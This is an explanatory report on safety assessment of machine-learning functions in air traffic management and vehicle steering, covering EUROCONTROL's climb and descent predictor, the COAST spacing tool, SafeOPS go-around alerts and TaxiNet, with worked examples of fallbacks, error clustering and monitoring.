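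R-17 requires the module to handle up to 100 requests per second, and Curtain sends a request whenever it builds or updates a trajectory. One copy of the module running at that rate could serve less than 3 percent of the roughly 3,500 trajectories per second that EASA's estimate implies, so the Network Manager would need at least 35 copies, and more at busy times. It may well plan to run that many, because ETFMS already spreads its flights over several parallel processes. But EASA does not give the number of processes, and Krastev does not explain whether the limit applies to each copy or to all of them together.

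### A new aircraft type, from cause to fallback

Outsiders cannot follow one of the team's own failure cases from beginning to end without the Excel file, but they can reconstruct one from the requirements and EASA's explanation of the software. Suppose an airline starts flying a turboprop that did not exist when the developers collected their data. It climbs at 1,000 feet per minute at the altitude in question.

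To compute the flight's trajectory, Curtain requests a climb rate from the library. The library uses a conversion table from training to turn the aircraft type into a number for the network, but the new type is not in the table. In the good case, the library returns an error code (R-02). Curtain has a rule for that code (R-05) and takes the rate from the BADA tables instead (R-01), provided EUROCONTROL has added the new type to them. The flight then gets the same trajectory it would have had before the network existed, and no service degrades.

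Replacing invalid inputs and reporting them are both sensible, but replacing them can prevent the library from reporting them. According to EASA, the library's configuration can include ways to replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. If it substitutes the code of a common aircraft type such as the Airbus A320, the network receives a valid input and returns, for example, 1,600 feet per minute. The library then has no reason to issue an error code. R-03 and R-04 have to catch the mistake in Curtain, and checking only that the rate lies between 0 and 5,000 will not catch it. EASA does not say whether the developers chose to replace or report invalid aircraft types.

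A new airport is harder to notice than a new aircraft because the network's input is each airport's latitude and longitude, so no lookup fails. The developers chose coordinates because they worked much better than encoding the airports' names. For a new airport, the network predicts from what it learned about nearby airports. This may be good enough unless the new airport has, for example, a noise rule that keeps departures low for longer.

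### Slow predictions and crashes

Incorrect predictions are only half of the analysis. The other half concerns interruptions, and here the fallback is weaker than the table suggests.

R-09 requires an alarm when a prediction takes too long. Krastev does not require Curtain to switch to the BADA tables at that point, although the rules under R-05 could include the switch. Because the library shares a process with the trajectory calculation, Curtain has to wait for the answer. If the library never returns, Curtain never reaches a timer check placed after the call, so that check cannot raise the alarm. Detecting this failure takes a watchdog outside the waiting code. *Guidance Material* lists watchdogs among the usual subjects of software requirements, but Krastev's list does not mention them.

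Krastev's team expected R-01 to reduce all three total interruptions, and it can do so when the network returns nothing or returns too late. A process crash caused by the library is worse because it also stops the fallback code. Restarting the process may not help for long. EASA explains that ETFMS assigns each flight to one process and sends all of that flight's messages there. If one flight's data caused the crash, the restarted process may receive the same flight and crash again. A rule that switches the network off after a crash would break this loop with almost no loss, because the old tables would take over.

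The first of Krastev's three assumptions, A-01, also concerns shared resources, though it reads more like a warning. If the system runs out of memory, disk space or processor time, Curtain and other processes will be affected along with the network, because they all use the same machines. This is a common cause failure in which the fallback fails with the function it backs up. Krastev nevertheless finds no effect on the Network Manager's analysis of common causes. That is defensible for whole processes, which already shared those machines, but the network now also uses the same memory and processor time.

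So the resource monitoring in R-12 matters a good deal. Yet Krastev leaves out R-09 and R-12, the two alarms for daily operation, when he lists the requirements to add permanently to the Network Manager's baseline safety case (R-01 to R-07, R-10, R-13 and R-14). The baseline may already contain similar alarms. If it doesn't, the permanent requirements would cover the choice of a recognised technology but not the monitoring that would warn of a coming interruption.

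### What Curtain can compare a prediction with

R-04 requires "a set of established criteria" for validating predictions but does not define them. The obvious choice is to compare each prediction with the rate in the BADA tables. Curtain could reject any prediction that differs from that rate by more than a certain percentage, which would be set using the tests under R-10.

Two invented flights show a weakness of this check. For both, the table gives 2,000 feet per minute and the network predicts 1,620, which is 19 percent lower. The first aircraft is full and climbs at 1,600, so the network is almost exactly right. The second is nearly empty and climbs at 2,300, so the network is 30 percent too low. With a limit of 15 percent, Curtain rejects both predictions and falls back to the table, whose rate is 25 percent too high for the full aircraft. With a limit of 25 percent, it accepts both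 predictions, including the bad one. No limit can separate the two flights, because the table and the network give the same rates for both and Curtain does not have the actual rates.

The network is useful only where it departs from the tables, so a check that uses the tables as its standard will tend to reject the largest corrections, whether they are right or wrong. The gain measured in a replay without this check would therefore overstate the gain in service. A false alarm does little harm, however, because the flight gets the trajectory it would get today. That is a good reason to start with a strict limit on departures from the tables and relax it as evidence comes in.

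Operators are a further check. Krastev notes that they will be able to see whether a trajectory is realistic, as they can now. They may spot a single absurd climb, but they are unlikely to notice that eight flights in an hour climb a little too steeply.

For each airline, aircraft type and airport, Curtain could compare the prediction with a better reference, the rates that similar flights achieved in the past week, which are already in the Network Manager's archive. If an airline has begun to load its aircraft more heavily, the median rate for those flights will be perhaps 1,620 feet per minute while the network still predicts 2,000. This check would not depend on the network or BADA, and it would catch slow changes that both miss.

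### Does the network depend on its own fallback?

A backup helps most when it does not share the main system's weaknesses. But one of the network's inputs, the planned climb rate, seems to come from the same BADA tables as the fallback. The developers named this input FTFM_CLIMB_RATE, after the filed tactical flight model, the profile that the Network Manager calculates from the flight plan. EASA does not say where the rate comes from, but when it compares the old and new error rates, it labels the old calculation, which uses the tables, "current (FTFM)".

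The developers ranked about 40 candidate inputs by importance, and the rate from the filed profile came second to the altitude band for both climbs and descents.

If a flight plan contains the wrong aircraft type, the tables return the rate for that type, and the network receives both the wrong type and the wrong rate. The two predictions may then agree closely, and a check that compares them will pass. Agreement between the network and the tables is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate methods.

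If EUROCONTROL improves the BADA tables, the fallback improves at once, but the network has learned to correct the old tables' errors and will go on correcting errors that no longer exist. Each new version of the tables would therefore require retesting the network and probably retraining it. Once the network is in service, the profile that Curtain computes from the flight plan will also contain the network's rates. The Network Manager would have to keep running the legacy calculation separately, or the network would receive its own output as input.

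One advantage of this dependence is that the legacy calculation would have to run for every flight to feed the network, so a fault in it would probably be noticed quickly, whereas a fallback that nobody uses tends to deteriorate. This supports the third assumption, A-03, that Curtain cannot fail to compute an alternative prediction for all flights. Krastev justifies the assumption on the grounds that the function has worked for years. That is reasonable evidence, but the wording still allows failures for many flights, and the team had to modify Curtain to connect it to the network.

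### "By design": the assumption about consecutive errors

According to assumption A-02, consecutive incorrect predictions for different flights cannot occur "by design". Krastev links this assumption to incorrect flight plan data and incorrect radar codes, but not to incorrect demand data, where several simultaneous errors do the most damage.

Taken literally, the assumption is false for any network that makes errors at all. If 1 percent of predictions are incorrect and the errors are completely independent, the flight after an incorrect prediction still has a 1 percent chance of getting one too. Among 30,000 flights this happens about three times a day:

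30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3

Krastev presumably meant the weaker claim that errors will not come in long runs or large clusters. He justifies this by saying that the developers will find successive errors during development and integration testing and then improve the model. But this argument works only if the tests can reveal clusters.

How much depends on clustering is easy to calculate. Take 20 flights that leave the same airport in the same hour, and ask how likely it is that the network is wrong about at least 10 of them. With independent errors at a rate of 1 percent, the probability is

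Σ C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), for k from 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from 20. The result is about 2 in 10^15.

Now suppose that some condition the flights share is present 1 percent of the time and raises the error rate to 60 percent while it lasts. The rest of the time the error rate is 0.4 percent. The average stays the same:

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.004 ≈ 0.01

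While the condition lasts, the probability of at least 10 errors in 20 flights is 87 percent. The overall probability for a group of 20 is 0.01 × 0.87, or about 0.9 percent. A day with 30,000 flights contains 1,500 such groups. If errors were independent, a group with 10 or more errors would occur about once in a billion years. With the shared condition, there would be about 13 such groups a day. The numbers are invented, and 60 percent is a high error rate to assume, but the average error rate does not distinguish the two cases.

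It is not unusual for one condition to affect many flights at once. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic emptied aircraft across Europe within weeks. A network trained only on earlier flights would probably have predicted too slow a climb for most passenger flights at the same time. Wind, which is not among the ten inputs, can also affect a whole region for a day.

A software configuration error can also be a shared cause of failure. According to EASA, the library normalises each input with the mean and standard deviation from the training data, which it loads from a configuration. Suppose the planned climb rate in training had a mean of 1,500 feet per minute and a standard deviation of 500. A planned rate of 2,000 then becomes (2,000 − 1,500) / 500 = 1. If someone installs a new model with an old configuration whose mean is 1,700, the same rate becomes 0.6, the value that 1,800 had in training.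 This input is then 200 feet per minute too low for every flight. The library has a function that checks whether a predictor is consistent, but EASA's examples are checks that it has at least one model and at least one input field, and a configuration with the wrong mean would pass both.

As worded, A-02 excludes the most dangerous behaviour of a learned function from the analysis. The Network Manager could replace it with something testable, such as a limit on the share of incorrect predictions for any airline, airport or day. Developers could then measure whether the network meets that limit.

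### Learning assurance and what the tests can show

R-06 relies on learning assurance, EASA's term for planned evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model meet their requirements. Developers of aviation software usually trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network because its individual weights do not correspond to requirements, so the evidence has to come from how the network was made and from its measured behaviour.

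Developers first define the conditions the data must cover, then collect, label, clean and check the data. They split it into sets for training, for comparing versions and for testing. After training, they evaluate the model on the test set. They then convert it into the form that will run in operation and evaluate it again, because the conversion can introduce errors. They also examine how it performs on unusual inputs. EASA writes that the project carried out most of these activities. The example follows the first version of the guidance, from December 2021, and may not match the updated objectives in the 2024 paper.

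EASA's evidence that the data are complete and representative is thin. It argues that they are complete because they span almost three years and thousands of people use the archive every day, and representative because they cover the whole European area. These are good signs about the archive as a whole, but they do not show how many flights it contains for a rare aircraft type or a small airport. A count per type and airport would have shown this, and it could also have been used to decide when Curtain should prefer the tables.

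A more serious limitation is that the developers chose the test set at random from the same period as the training data. By EASA's figures, at most about 30 million flights supplied the 370 million samples, so each flight contributed roughly a dozen, one per altitude band. If the developers drew individual samples rather than whole flights, as EASA's wording suggests, nearly every test sample comes from a climb that also supplied training samples, with the same mass and wind. The network has about half a million weights for some 280 million training samples, so it cannot have memorised them all, and the effect on the measured accuracy may be small. But the test still measures how well the network fills gaps in the period it was trained on, whereas in operation it will always have to make predictions for a later period.

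A large test set does not solve this problem. EASA puts the test set at 25 million samples, although 5 percent of 370 million is 18.5 million. Either number is enough to estimate the average error very precisely, but an average of 1 percent is consistent with both of the cases calculated above. To distinguish them, the developers would have to group the test samples by airline, airport and day and look at the worst groups. They had more than enough data to do this, but EASA's account contains only overall comparisons. A test on months kept entirely out of training would also have been more informative. The replay of 18 December 2020 is the only published result of that kind.

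Robustness, meaning behaviour on unusual inputs, was still "to be investigated" when EASA published the example, including for the unknown aircraft types and airports. EASA relies on resilience, meaning that the legacy calculation will continue to deliver the service if the model reaches its limits. This works only if Curtain detects that the model has reached them. The fallback is meant to compensate for incomplete knowledge of the network, but the checks that trigger it require some of that same knowledge.

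Krastev's document has a table of the 18 requirements, with an empty column for evidence that the Network Manager has met each one. Krastev explains that the evidence would follow with a future software release if the Network Manager decided to go ahead. His conclusion that the requirements are "sufficient and appropriate" is therefore a claim about a plan. The security assessment in EASA's paper, however, assumes that the safety support requirements and mitigations "are in place", including a test that new versions have not made anything worse, but nothing published confirms that they were.

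### Monitoring over twelve months

European rules also require monitoring criteria for the time after a change. Krastev proposes three, normally measured over a rolling period of 12 months.

| Property | What the Network Manager measures |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Reported and investigated cases of incorrect output caused by the network module; time from the report to the correction |
| Reliability | Unplanned interruptions because trajectory errors exceeded a set rate |
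| Availability | Hours of lost service from such interruptions |

The integrity criterion depends on somebody noticing a problem, reporting it, and tracing it to the network. This is likely to happen with an impossible trajectory. It may not happen when the forecast is 38 flights and 46 arrive, because controllers can attribute the difference to late departures, route changes, or other ordinary causes. A low count of reported problems could therefore mean that the network works well or that people attribute its errors to those causes.

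A rolling 12-month total is also slow to show a change. If reports triple in one month, from the usual three to nine, the total rises only from 36 to 42. That 17 percent increase would be easy to dismiss.

The Network Manager could monitor the network much better by comparing its predictions every night with radar records of how each aircraft actually climbed. The developers used these records to train the network. The comparison would give the error for each flight without waiting for anyone to complain. Suppose an airline has 100 departures a day and the network is normally wrong about one of them. If a change in loading raises the error rate to 60 percent, the next morning's list will have about 60 errors for that airline. The Network Manager could then use the BADA tables for the airline's flights until it had retrained the network. This seems the most valuable monitor available for a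 learned function, and it needs no new sensor, but it would find the errors a day too late for the first flights affected.

### EASA's rules and the predictor in 2026

Learning assurance is not yet a legal requirement. The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is using it as the basis for regulations. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported on the first proposal in November 2025. EASA describes the proposal, NPA 2025-07, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

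The first proposal is general. A second, which Bailey expected in 2026, will adapt it to each area of aviation. Providers such as the Network Manager will need the second proposal to know exactly what applies to them. EASA has also released a third version of the concept paper for consultation. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, none of which the climb and descent predictor uses. EASA places the predictor at its lowest level, 1A, because it only makes information more precise and does not suggest decisions.

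EUROCONTROL had suspended work on the predictor by 2024, as Gheorghe reported. If it resumed the project, the developers would first have to retrain the network, because their data end in September 2020, during the pandemic. They would then have to fill in Krastev's empty column under rules that EASA has not finished.

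## Spacing and go-around predictions shown to air traffic controllers

The climb and descent predictor feeds other software, so its errors pass through several calculations before anyone acts on them. Two other machine-learning functions in European air traffic management show their output directly to controllers. EUROCONTROL's COAST (Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool) trains models that set the distances displayed between landing aircraft. SafeOPS, a research project that published its final technical report in 2022, predicted go-arounds, landings that the crew breaks off.

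### Headwind and the two target distances

An aircraft leaves behind turbulent air, called wake turbulence, which can upset another aircraft that follows too closely. Controllers traditionally keep a minimum distance that depends on the weight classes of the two aircraft. But wake turbulence fades with time, and on a windy day the same distance takes longer to fly.

Suppose the minimum is 5 nautical miles (NM) and aircraft approach the runway at 140 knots. In still air the follower lands 5 / 140 × 3,600 ≈ 129 seconds after the leader, and the runway takes 28 landings an hour. A headwind of 30 knots cuts the speed over the ground to 110 knots. The gap grows to 164 seconds and the runway takes only 22 landings. Time-based separation keeps the 129 seconds and shortens the distance instead:

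110 × 129 / 3,600 ≈ 3.9 NM

No controller could do this for every pair of aircraft in changing wind, so a separation tool displays the result as a mark behind the leading aircraft. This mark, the final target distance (FTD), shows the smallest gap allowed when the leader reaches the start of the runway. The gap tends to shrink before then because the leader slows to its landing speed while the follower is still flying faster. A second mark, the initial target distance (ITD), shows the larger gap the controller should set up before the leader slows. For example, if the gap will shrink by 0.8 NM, an FTD of 3.9 NM requires an ITD of 4.7 NM.

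It is unclear whether any airport uses COAST's trained models. Controllers at London Heathrow have used time-based separation since 2015, but their tool was developed with the British air traffic provider NATS. EASA writes that EUROCONTROL's time-based concept is in use "for certain airports" but does not name them. EASA treats the machine-learning version as a library that an approved organisation would still have to build into its equipment, after which the local air traffic provider would need approval to use it. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and reports tests on data from major European airports, which it does not name.

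### Too short or too long

COAST's main model predicts how long the follower will need to reach the runway from each point of its approach. If the predicted groundspeed is 110 knots and the aircraft flies at 120, it covers the displayed 3.9 NM in 118 seconds and arrives 11 seconds too early, when the wake is stronger than assumed in the rule. If the predicted groundspeed is 120 knots and the aircraft flies at 110, the displayed spacing is 4.3 NM. The aircraft then needs 141 seconds to cover it, and the runway handles about 26 landings an hour instead of 28.

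The FMEA needs separate rows for a spacing distance that is too long and one that is too short. The first error reduces capacity, while the second can lead to all three hazards in the safety assessment that EASA presents: the following aircraft may encounter the leader's wake, come closer to the leader than radar separation allows, or reach the runway before the leader has left it.

EUROCONTROL turned the hazards into nine safety criteria: five for wake turbulence, three for mid-air collisions and one for the runway. Each requires that a given event be no more likely per approach than under distance-based separation. For wake encounters at the minimum spacing, the comparison is with "reasonable worst-case conditions", and the design uses low wind as its reference. In the example's headwind, distance-based separation gave the following aircraft an unplanned extra 35 seconds, which time-based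 separation removes. A flight on a windy day can therefore be less protected than before even though the criterion is met.

The assessment is also generic, so each provider has to carry out its own assessment for its airport, including the choice of software assurance level. EUROCONTROL envisages level 3, one step stricter than for the climb and descent predictor.

### Limits, buffers and bounds

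Even under the old rule, the time between two aircraft varied because pilots fly at different speeds. COAST uses that variation as its baseline. For each aircraft type, the provider measures the times that result from the distance minimum in low wind and takes three values from them. For example, 50 percent of flights might have less than 129 seconds, 10 percent less than 122 and 1 percent less than 116. With time-based separation, in any wind, at most 50, 10 and 1 percent of pairs placed exactly on the mark may fall below these respective times.

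A model that predicts the average flight well cannot meet the 1 percent limit by itself, because about half of all flights are faster than average. COAST therefore trains further models that predict a buffer, the extra distance needed to keep the errors within each limit. In the example, a 0.4 NM buffer increases the distance from 3.9 to 4.3 NM. The unexpectedly fast aircraft now takes about 130 seconds to fly it, which is enough. An aircraft that flies as predicted takes about 142 seconds, so the landing rate drops to about 25 an hour, which is still higher than the 22 under the distance rule. De Petris and colleagues keep the prediction and the buffer in separate models so that engineers can see how much of a distance comes from expected behaviour and how much from uncertainty.

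The tool then combines the results. With d50, d10 and d1 as the distances that satisfy the three limits, including buffers,

wake distance = the smaller of (distance minimum) and (largest of d50, d10, d1)

displayed FTD = the largest of (wake distance, radar minimum, runway distance)

where the runway distance gives the leader enough time to leave the runway. If the distance minimum is 5 NM and the radar minimum is 3, no wake prediction, however wrong, can move the mark outside the range from 3 to 5. The worst case in the example is a display of 3 NM, which at 110 knots lasts 98 seconds, 31 seconds less than intended. That is a serious error, but engineers can work out its consequences in advance, which they could not do if the model's output went to the screen unchecked.

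The upper bound also serves as the fallback to distance-based separation. If uncertainty in the models raises the calculated spacing to 5.3 NM, the controller still sees the distance-based minimum of 5 NM. The tool also uses the distance minimum when no time-based minimum exists for the follower's type. EUROCONTROL describes a version of the FTD mark that works with distance minima alone, so the mark can stay on the screen after a return to the old rule.

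These bounds do not help if the tool is using the wrong pair of aircraft. It takes the pair from the planned landing sequence, and every wake separation rule depends on which aircraft is in front. If that sequence is out of date and puts a heavy jet behind a light one when the heavy jet is actually ahead, the learned distance and the minimum distance will both be wrong.

### The same error rate everywhere

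De Petris and colleagues require more than a good average. They define safety-critical applications as those that must respect a "predefined homogeneous error rate": a maximum share of errors that holds for every combination of inputs. For a prediction f(x), a buffer b(x) and a true value y, the requirement is

P( f(x) + b(x) < y ) < α

for each group of cases, where α is the accepted error rate. Only underestimates count as errors here, because a distance that is too short is the dangerous kind. If α is 2 percent, the buffer has to be large enough in 98 percent of cases.

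The following results for 10,000 landings, with a limit of 1 percent, are invented.

| Aircraft type | Landings | Distance too short | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| B | 2,600 | 13 | 0.5% |
| C | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 88 | 0.88% |

The model passes overall, but one in ten landings by type C aircraft is spaced too closely. Good results for other types don't help a crew that always flies type C.

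COAST deals with this through coverage functions, which look up whether the models have stayed within their limits on data not used for training. It checks each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind condition, as well as some combinations of weight class and wind. Type C would fail, and COAST would replace the learned models for that type with conservative ones. The conservative models use the type's average airspeed in similar wind, or the worst behaviour in its weight class if the type is too rare for an average, and add a large buffer. Only 4 percent of landings in the example would then have a longer gap than necessary, and the error rate among the rest would be 0.5 percent. This fallback is more useful than the BADA tables were for the climb predictor, because it is triggered by a record of measured errors and its predictions are conservative.

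Rare types fail the check even if the models handle them well. When a group has no errors in n landings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). A group therefore needs about 300 error-free landings before the provider can be confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. COAST relaxes the limit slightly to avoid a sharp cut-off, so a group that passes may be a little over the limit.

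The method's main weakness follows from its need for data. COAST accepts a flight if its airline and its aircraft type each pass, without checking that airline's flights with that type. De Petris and colleagues concede that this treats the features as independent, which is usually unrealistic. In their example, an airline fails because of one badly predicted type, and its well-predicted flights lose the benefit of the learned models. That only reduces capacity. It is more worrying when a badly predicted combination passes. Suppose an airline and an aircraft type each have 4,000 landings, with 100 in common. If 12 of those 100 are too close, and only 8 of the other 3,900 in each group, then each group has 20 errors in 4,000, or 0.5 percent. Both pass comfortably, so the tool uses the learned models for a combination with an error rate of 12 percent. Checking every combination would reveal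 this, but 100 landings are too few to approve a combination, so many more flights would fall back to the conservative models.

Errors can cluster in time even if the error rate is the same for every aircraft type and airline, as the earlier calculation for groups of 20 departures showed. If the wind forecast for the approach is wrong for an hour, the distances behind many consecutive aircraft may be too short, whatever their type.

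After training, engineers check for other problems by comparing the learned distances with those of a simple physical model, retraining on slightly different data to see whether the results change, and testing rare or unseen conditions. The comparison with the physical model could catch gross errors, but EASA's text of the requirement still has a placeholder for the pass criterion. The framework also leaves out monitoring in operation, although radar records the actual time between successive landings.

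Controllers can do little to check the FTD. A clinician can compare a computer-drawn outline with the scan, but a controller who sees 3.9 NM on the screen can compare it only with the old table, which the tool is supposed to depart from. EASA nevertheless puts the FTD in category 1A, like the climb and descent predictor, and the ITD one step higher, because controllers have always worked to a given minimum while the ITD is new to them. The categories describe how much a tool changes the controller's task, not how dangerous its errors are. If the ITD is too short, the controller still has an FTD to enforce, but if the FTD is too short, there is no comparable safeguard against wake turbulence.

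### Predicting go-arounds

About three approaches in a thousand end in a go-around. Most are harmless, but a busy runway that alternates arrivals and departures has little room for them. A departing aircraft may take off just as the arriving aircraft behind it breaks off its landing, and at some airports their standard routes then cross. When the arriving aircraft is in cloud, the controller may learn of the go-around late, because pilots fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate. The SafeOPS report *D3.2 Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) puts this delay at up to several tens of seconds, and an aircraft at 135 knots covers 0.75 NM in 20 seconds.

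The SafeOPS project trained a model to warn controllers of go-arounds in advance. The Munich data contained 227,044 approaches, including 646 go-arounds. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Precision is the share of alerts that are followed by a go-around, and recall is the share of go-arounds that are preceded by an alert. The warning times below assume an approach at 135 knots and a go-around 0.9 NM from the runway, as in the project's simulation.

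| Distance from runway at prediction | Warning time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 NM | 29 seconds | 88% | 34% |
| 4 NM | 83 seconds | 87% | 21% |
| 6 NM | 136 seconds | 91% | 8% |

Earlier warnings cover fewer go-arounds. Precision is highest at 6 NM, but that figure probably rests on very few cases. All the figures are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total, and with 50 alerts at 2 NM (44 correct), 31 at 4 NM (27 correct) and 11 at 6 NM (10 correct). With 10 of 11 alerts correct, the true precision at 6 NM could be between about 59 and almost 100 percent.

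The model also has a reported precision of 99.8 percent for landings at 4 NM, but 99.7 percent of all approaches end in a landing anyway. The overall go-around rate is 2.85 per thousand approaches, and it is still about 2.25 per thousand when the tool gives no alert at 4 NM. The controller therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

### What controllers did with an alert

Beller and colleagues ran a simple simulation with five controllers in the summer of 2022 to find out how they would use the alerts. In each case, one aircraft approached to land while another waited to depart in front of it. The researchers scripted the alerts, some true and some false, instead of running the model. Aircraft in the air had to stay 3 NM apart horizontally or 300 metres vertically. The table gives the result for each case and the number of instructions and coordination calls the controller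 had to make.

| Alert | If the aircraft does go around | If it would have landed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only 1.93 NM apart with too little height between them; 6 actions | Normal landing and departure; 3 actions |
| At 2 NM | Practically unchanged | Unchanged |
| At 4 NM | More than 1,000 metres of height between them; 4 actions | Unnecessary go-around; 4 actions |
| At 6 NM | More than 1,000 metres of height between them, departure delayed; 5 actions | Landing, but departure delayed; 3 actions |

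The alert at 2 NM, where the model has its best recall, came too late to use because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off. When the alert came at 6 NM, the controllers kept the departing aircraft off the runway, so it missed its gap between two arrivals whether the alert was true or false.

A false alert at 4 NM causes the go-around it predicts. When the alert came, the departing aircraft was standing on the runway. The controllers held it there because they did not want it to take off in front of an expected go-around. The arriving aircraft could not land on the occupied runway, so they ordered it to go around.

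Beller and colleagues conclude that false alerts did not worsen the safety measures they investigated, which cover only the separation between the two aircraft. The researchers excluded loss of control and collisions with terrain, so the simulation cannot show that an unnecessary go-around is as safe as a landing. They simulated a single traffic situation with one set of aircraft weights and speeds, and they acknowledge that this makes the safety findings hard to generalise.

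### False alerts and missed alerts

Abate and Humm looked for less direct effects. They started from EUROCONTROL's Accident-Incident Model, a set of fault trees for different kinds of accident, and added events that the tool could introduce, including a misleading prediction and a controller's misjudgement based on it. In one of their scenarios, a controller expects a go-around and lets another aircraft or a vehicle cross the runway, but the arriving aircraft lands. They consider this very unlikely because controllers learn never to base a decision on an assumption. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) add in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that if a controller responds to an alert by cancelling a take-off that has already begun, the aircraft is more likely to run off the runway.

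Missed alerts are far more common than false ones. In 100,000 approaches at the Munich rates, the model at 4 NM would correctly predict about 60 of 285 go-arounds, miss the other 225, and give 9 false alerts. Beller and colleagues did not simulate the misses because they assumed that a go-around without an alert is the same as a go-around today.

That assumption holds only if controllers behave as they do today. A controller who has seen the alerts come true for a year may start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the aircraft will land, and stop preparing for a go-around. All five controllers whom Abate and Humm asked about this said they would always prepare for an unannounced go-around. Two of them rated how likely the tool was to mislead them at 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. These answers deserve some weight because the controllers know their work, but people are poor at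 predicting habits they have not yet formed. Beller, Humm and colleagues seem to have seen the problem too, as they want controllers to be taught that a take-off clearance must not depend on the absence of an alert.

Some controllers would have preferred a simpler tool that reliably detects a go-around as soon as it begins. It could not prevent a departure already under way, but it would shorten the wait for the pilot's call, and the absence of an alert would mean, as controllers expect, that no go-around had begun. Beller, Humm and colleagues admit that this tool would be cheaper and easier to approve. They did not fully assess the safety of the predictive version, which never left the research stage.

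### Opposite costs

COAST and SafeOPS both trade safety against capacity, and their developers settled the trade in opposite ways.

| | COAST | SafeOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Error that mainly costs capacity | Distance too long | False alert |
| Error that matters more for safety | Distance too short | Missed go-around |
| Error the design keeps rare | Distance too short | False alert |
| What remains if the tool gives no usable prediction | Conservative models or the distance minimum | The controller's present procedure |

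COAST produces many distances that are slightly too long so that few are too short. SafeOPS misses about four in five go-arounds to keep false alerts rare. Abate and Humm explain that controllers want to be able to treat an alert as almost certain, especially when they are busy.

The choice makes sense given what each tool replaces. COAST replaces a minimum distance that protected the following aircraft, so a wrong prediction removes protection. SafeOPS adds a warning to procedures that stay in force, so a missed go-around leaves controllers no worse off unless they have come to rely on the tool. Because go-arounds are so rare, better recall could also lead to many unnecessary ones. Suppose a more sensitive setting found 60 percent of go-arounds with a precision of 20 percent. In 100,000 approaches, it would correctly predict 171 go-arounds and give 684 false alerts. If controllers responded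 as they did at 4 NM, there would be 969 go-arounds instead of 285.

A low average number of false alerts is still not enough, for the reason De Petris and colleagues give. The model might find most go-arounds that follow an unstable approach and none caused by a blocked runway, and no one could tell from the overall recall of 21 percent. The test set had about 27 correct alerts, too few to measure recall for each cause with much confidence. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* recommends showing only highly probable go-arounds and giving controllers more warning, but with both changes the model predicted only 8 percent of go-arounds at 6 NM.

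COAST would also be easier for a provider to monitor in use than the go-around model, because every landing shows whether COAST's distance was long enough. An alert at 4 NM leads the controller to order the go-around it predicts, so a false alert would look correct in the records, and the measured precision would approach 100 percent however poor the model was. To measure the true precision, a provider would have to run the model for months without showing its alerts to anyone.

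## Learned steering inputs: aircraft taxiing and car lane centring

The spacing tool and the go-around model inform an air traffic controller, who decides what to do. In aircraft taxiing and car lane centring, software acts on the prediction at once. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the vehicle is from a line, and a conventional steering controller turns the wheels accordingly, many times a second. Whether an error does harm depends on its size, how long it lasts and where the vehicle is.

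### Hazard contribution modes

As with the road-grip estimator, "wrong output" is too broad a failure mode here. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) propose categories for the ways a learned component's output can bring the whole system into a hazardous state. Output is "expected" if the component performs at least as well in operation as it did in validation, and "unexpected" if the component behaves in a way that nobody anticipated or saw in tests. Output is "accurate" if it stays within set bounds around the right value, and "with error" otherwise.

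| Hazard contribution mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance to a lane marking correctly, but roadworks have made that marking invalid |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make lane markings seem farther away than they are, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, the best move by its training, while the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
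| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

An ordinary FMEA is most likely to miss the roadworks case because the network works as trained. The car still follows the old line into the next lane because the developers trained the network to find the wrong thing.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish between accuracy bounds, the requirement and the safety threshold. Output outside the accuracy bounds is imprecise but acceptable if it still meets the requirement. Output that breaks the requirement has failed. The safety threshold comes from the safety limits of the whole system and may differ from both. In their diagram, one accurate output is unsafe while a less accurate one is safe, which can happen when errors in one direction are more dangerous than in the other.

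Smith and colleagues intend the modes to supplement FMEA, since some failures cause no hazard and some hazards arise without a failure. The modes also indicate where to put a safety measure. Better training data, a better training objective and more thorough tests can prevent many expected problems. For unexpected ones, Smith and colleagues rely more on runtime monitors, a way to disengage the component, and a second implementation of the function. But a team can hardly list unexpected outputs in advance, since listing an output makes it expected. The two unexpected modes are therefore mostly a reason to require a monitor whatever the rest of the analysis finds.

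### One metre in two positions

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a network that uses a camera on the wing of a Cessna Caravan to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a steering law for these estimates:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle in degrees, p the estimated distance to the right of the line in metres, and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing along it, but the network places it 1 m to the right. The controller turns the nosewheel 0.74 degrees to the left. At 5 metres per second, with 5 m between the nosewheel and the main wheels, the aircraft moves only about 3 cm sideways in the first second. If the error persists, the aircraft settles 1 m to the left of the line, where the estimate is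 zero. The aircraft still meets Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, which according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

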